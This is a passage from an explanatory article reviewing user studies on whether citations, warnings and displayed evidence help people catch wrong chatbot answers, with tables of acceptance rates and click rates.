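| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

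When answers had no explanation, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by about 6. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), but the 6-point rise was not statistically significant on its own. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

Most chatbots explain their answers, so the last two rows of the table are closer to ordinary use. In those rows, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 5.9 points and raised agreement with right ones by 1.7. Even with sources, more than two thirds of people accepted the wrong answer. A rough calculation from the percentages, treating the answers as independent, gives p = 0.07 for the 5.9-point drop, compared with 0.005 for the 10-point drop. The evidence that sources help is therefore weaker for the kind of answer people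 usually get.

Leaving out the explanation would not necessarily help people using a good chatbot, which is wrong far less often than Theta was. If the percentages in the table held for a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time, people would get 69 percent of questions right with sources alone, 72 percent with an explanation alone and 74 percent with both, compared with 90 percent if they accepted every answer.

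### Higher ratings, less agreement

Participants also rated, on 7-point scales, how confident they were in their own final answer and how well Theta had justified its answer. For wrong answers without an explanation, sources raised confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 and the justification rating from 2.81 to 3.90, but lowered agreement with those answers from 78.2 to 68.2 percent.

In this study, sources led people to rate wrong answers higher but accept them less often. The higher ratings in the Notre Dame experiment and in Li and Aral's therefore do not mean that citations led people to accept more wrong answers.

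The two results can occur together because the averages mix people who open sources with people who don't. Participants opened no sources in about three quarters of cases, and an unopened link can make an answer look better supported without revealing that it is wrong. Several participants wrote that Theta was more credible because it gave sources. Those who opened a source could discover the mistake, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when it conflicted with its sources. People who had opened a source rated the justification for wrong answers at 4.08, and those who hadn't rated it at 4.87.

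Some of the extra confidence was also justified. The confidence ratings were about participants' own answers, and someone who reads a page and rejects a wrong answer has good reason to be more confident. The justification rating is closer to the trust ratings in the other experiments because it is about the chatbot's answer.

When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 19.5 percent of the time without sources, 24.2 percent with sources they left unopened and 37.0 percent with sources they opened. People opened sources in only a quarter of cases, so those cases account for a little over half of the overall improvement. The rest came from cases in which people opened nothing, and it is small enough to be due to chance.

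The protective effect also depends on what the pages contain. An irrelevant page can't correct a wrong answer, but its link may still impress people who don't open it. Kim and colleagues expected that junk or broken links would not help and could do harm, but they did not test any. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) includes a table of 18 studies on how people handle AI errors, but the table describes no test of wrong answers with irrelevant sources. Sohn and colleagues compared supporting sources with unrelated ones, but with only six participants. Whether irrelevant citations make people accept more wrong answers is still an open question.

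### Who checks

Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Another 45 opened at least one source for each of the four answers that had sources, and the remaining 74 did so for one, two or three of those answers. Participants were no more likely to open a source when Theta was wrong than when it was right.

Participants answered 60.1 percent of questions correctly when they opened a source and 49.2 percent when they did not. The gap was larger when Theta was wrong (37.0 against 24.2 percent) than when it was right (81.7 against 74.8 percent). As with the hover checks at Notre Dame, participants chose when to check, so this does not prove that opening the source caused the gain. People who click may read more carefully and think longer, so they might have done better than the others even without sources.

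If the frequent clickers were also more accurate on the four questions that came without sources, carefulness would explain part of the gap. A stronger test would randomly assign who has to read a source. Reading probably still helped, since the pages mostly contained the right information. But it often failed to help, and people who opened a source for a wrong answer still agreed with Theta 63 percent of the time.

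In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could look anywhere on the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199, 82 consulted at least one page outside AI tools for every question, 63 never did, and the other 54 did so for some questions but not others. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people did not check wrong answers more often than right ones.

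People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other websites. This fits the idea of trust as anti-monitoring, as does the correlation between hovering and low ratings at Notre Dame. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, so consulting other websites could also have lowered trust. Someone who had just found two or three mistakes in the chatbot's answers would presumably report less trust.

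Visiting more websites did not predict better answers. This may be because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a participant who looked up the question could easily find a page that repeated the mistake. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of people who use several tools rather than from using them.

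The study probably overstates how often people check. Most people who started the survey left after learning they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording their browsing. The survey page also had a web search button that encouraged them to look things up.

### Clicks in everyday use

In ordinary searches, people rarely open the sources that an AI summary cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes browsing data that 900 US adults agreed to share. In March 2025, they clicked a source inside Google's AI summary on 1 percent of the visits where a summary appeared. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits without a summary.

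Google objected that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset," according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The data covered 68,879 searches. The objection somewhat weakens the comparison of click rates, 8 versus 15 percent, because Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need little further reading. It matters less for the 1 percent rate of opening cited sources, because opening one would still be uncommon even if the true rate were several times higher.

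Experiments have recorded higher rates. In a smaller study in the same paper, Kim and colleagues watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud. These participants checked sources far more often than those in the online experiment.

| Setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches, Pew Research Center | Clicking a source in the AI summary | 1% of visits |
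| Notre Dame experiment, Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Online experiment, Kim and colleagues | Opening a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Video calls, Kim and colleagues | Opening a source | 63.8% of answers with sources |

The settings differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but people may check sources more when they are trying to answer a hard question correctly or when a researcher is watching. The experimental rates are therefore poor estimates of how often people check them at home.

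Clicks on citations are an imperfect measure of checking. Someone may open a source out of interest in the subject, or doubt an answer and start a new search instead of clicking its links. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, only 1 percent of the non-AI pages that participants visited came from the chatbot's links. The search button partly explains that figure, but the result still shows that people can check an answer often without using its citations. A low click rate also doesn't prove overreliance, because many everyday answers are right or too unimportant to check.

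### Warnings and prompts

A general warning is the easiest change for a company to make, but warnings have had weak and mixed effects. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They also describe an experiment with 400 people that tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. More specific information looks more promising. In another study they cite, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task.

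Encouraging users to ask for sources can also make citations more common. In Kim and colleagues' video calls, ChatGPT supplied sources for 17 of 48 tasks at first. The researchers then showed participants sample prompts, including a request for supporting sources, and had them repeat the tasks. This time ChatGPT supplied sources for 30 of 47, but participants changed their final answer on only three. Having already settled on an answer may have made them reluctant to change it.

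Expressing doubt in the answer itself may also prompt more checks, as the words "I'm not sure" did in Sohn and colleagues' small study.

### Showing evidence beside the answer

Other researchers have tried putting the evidence next to the answer, so readers don't have to open a link. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people each rated the accuracy of nine AI-written answers on a 5-point scale. Three answers were accurate, three contained a minor invention and three a major one. For example, when the question was what happens to swallowed gum, the accurate answer was that it usually passes through the body. The minor invention was that it often blocks the intestines, and the major one was that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

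| What people saw | Accurate answers | Minor inventions | Major inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Answer and three Google results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Answer and a search they ran themselves | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Displaying search results lowered the ratings of invented answers and left those of accurate answers unchanged. Running a search also raised the ratings of accurate answers. Both groups thought less of the AI system overall than people who saw only the answers, which is reasonable, since two thirds of the answers contained invented information. The search results included a correct answer about nine times in ten, so this experiment can't show the effect of irrelevant results. Nahar and colleagues recommend testing that next.

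Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how much evidence to show users. They asked 162 people to judge whether AI-generated answers about three conservation articles were correct, and about 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and another read an AI-written explanation of the answer.

The last two columns of this table show estimates of how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. The estimates are based on the published averages for accuracy and acceptance, and assume that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

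| Evidence | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The paragraphs saved people more than a quarter of their time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, but this hides how poorly people detected errors after reading an AI explanation. They accepted nearly all the right answers and, by this estimate, well over half of the wrong ones.

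The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people, because participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer, right or wrong. A model told to look for errors might mislead people less. For answers that summarized or listed several points, people with the full article scored higher than those with the paragraphs, though the difference was not significant. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had mostly ignored the evidence, so the experiment measures how well evidence works when people use it, but not how often they would use it.

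Software can also point out the error directly. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested this on 90 people with statements about an online shop's customers. Four of ten statements were wrong. One put a ratio at over 2,000 when the data gave 1,844. The "citations" in this study are panels that show the calculation behind a number, not links to web pages. A third of participants saw the panels, with the errors marked in red, a third saw the computer code behind the statements, and the rest saw only the statements.

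On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), people rated the wrong statements at −2.17 with the panels, 0.03 with the code and 1.63 with no evidence. They rated the correct statements at 2.79, 2.40 and 1.11 respectively. The code helped people tell right statements from wrong ones even though nothing marked the errors. The panels helped more, but Law and colleagues did not test them without the red marking, so it is unclear how much of the added benefit came from the marking. The researchers also knew where to put the marks because they had planted the errors, whereas a working chatbot would first have to find its own mistakes.
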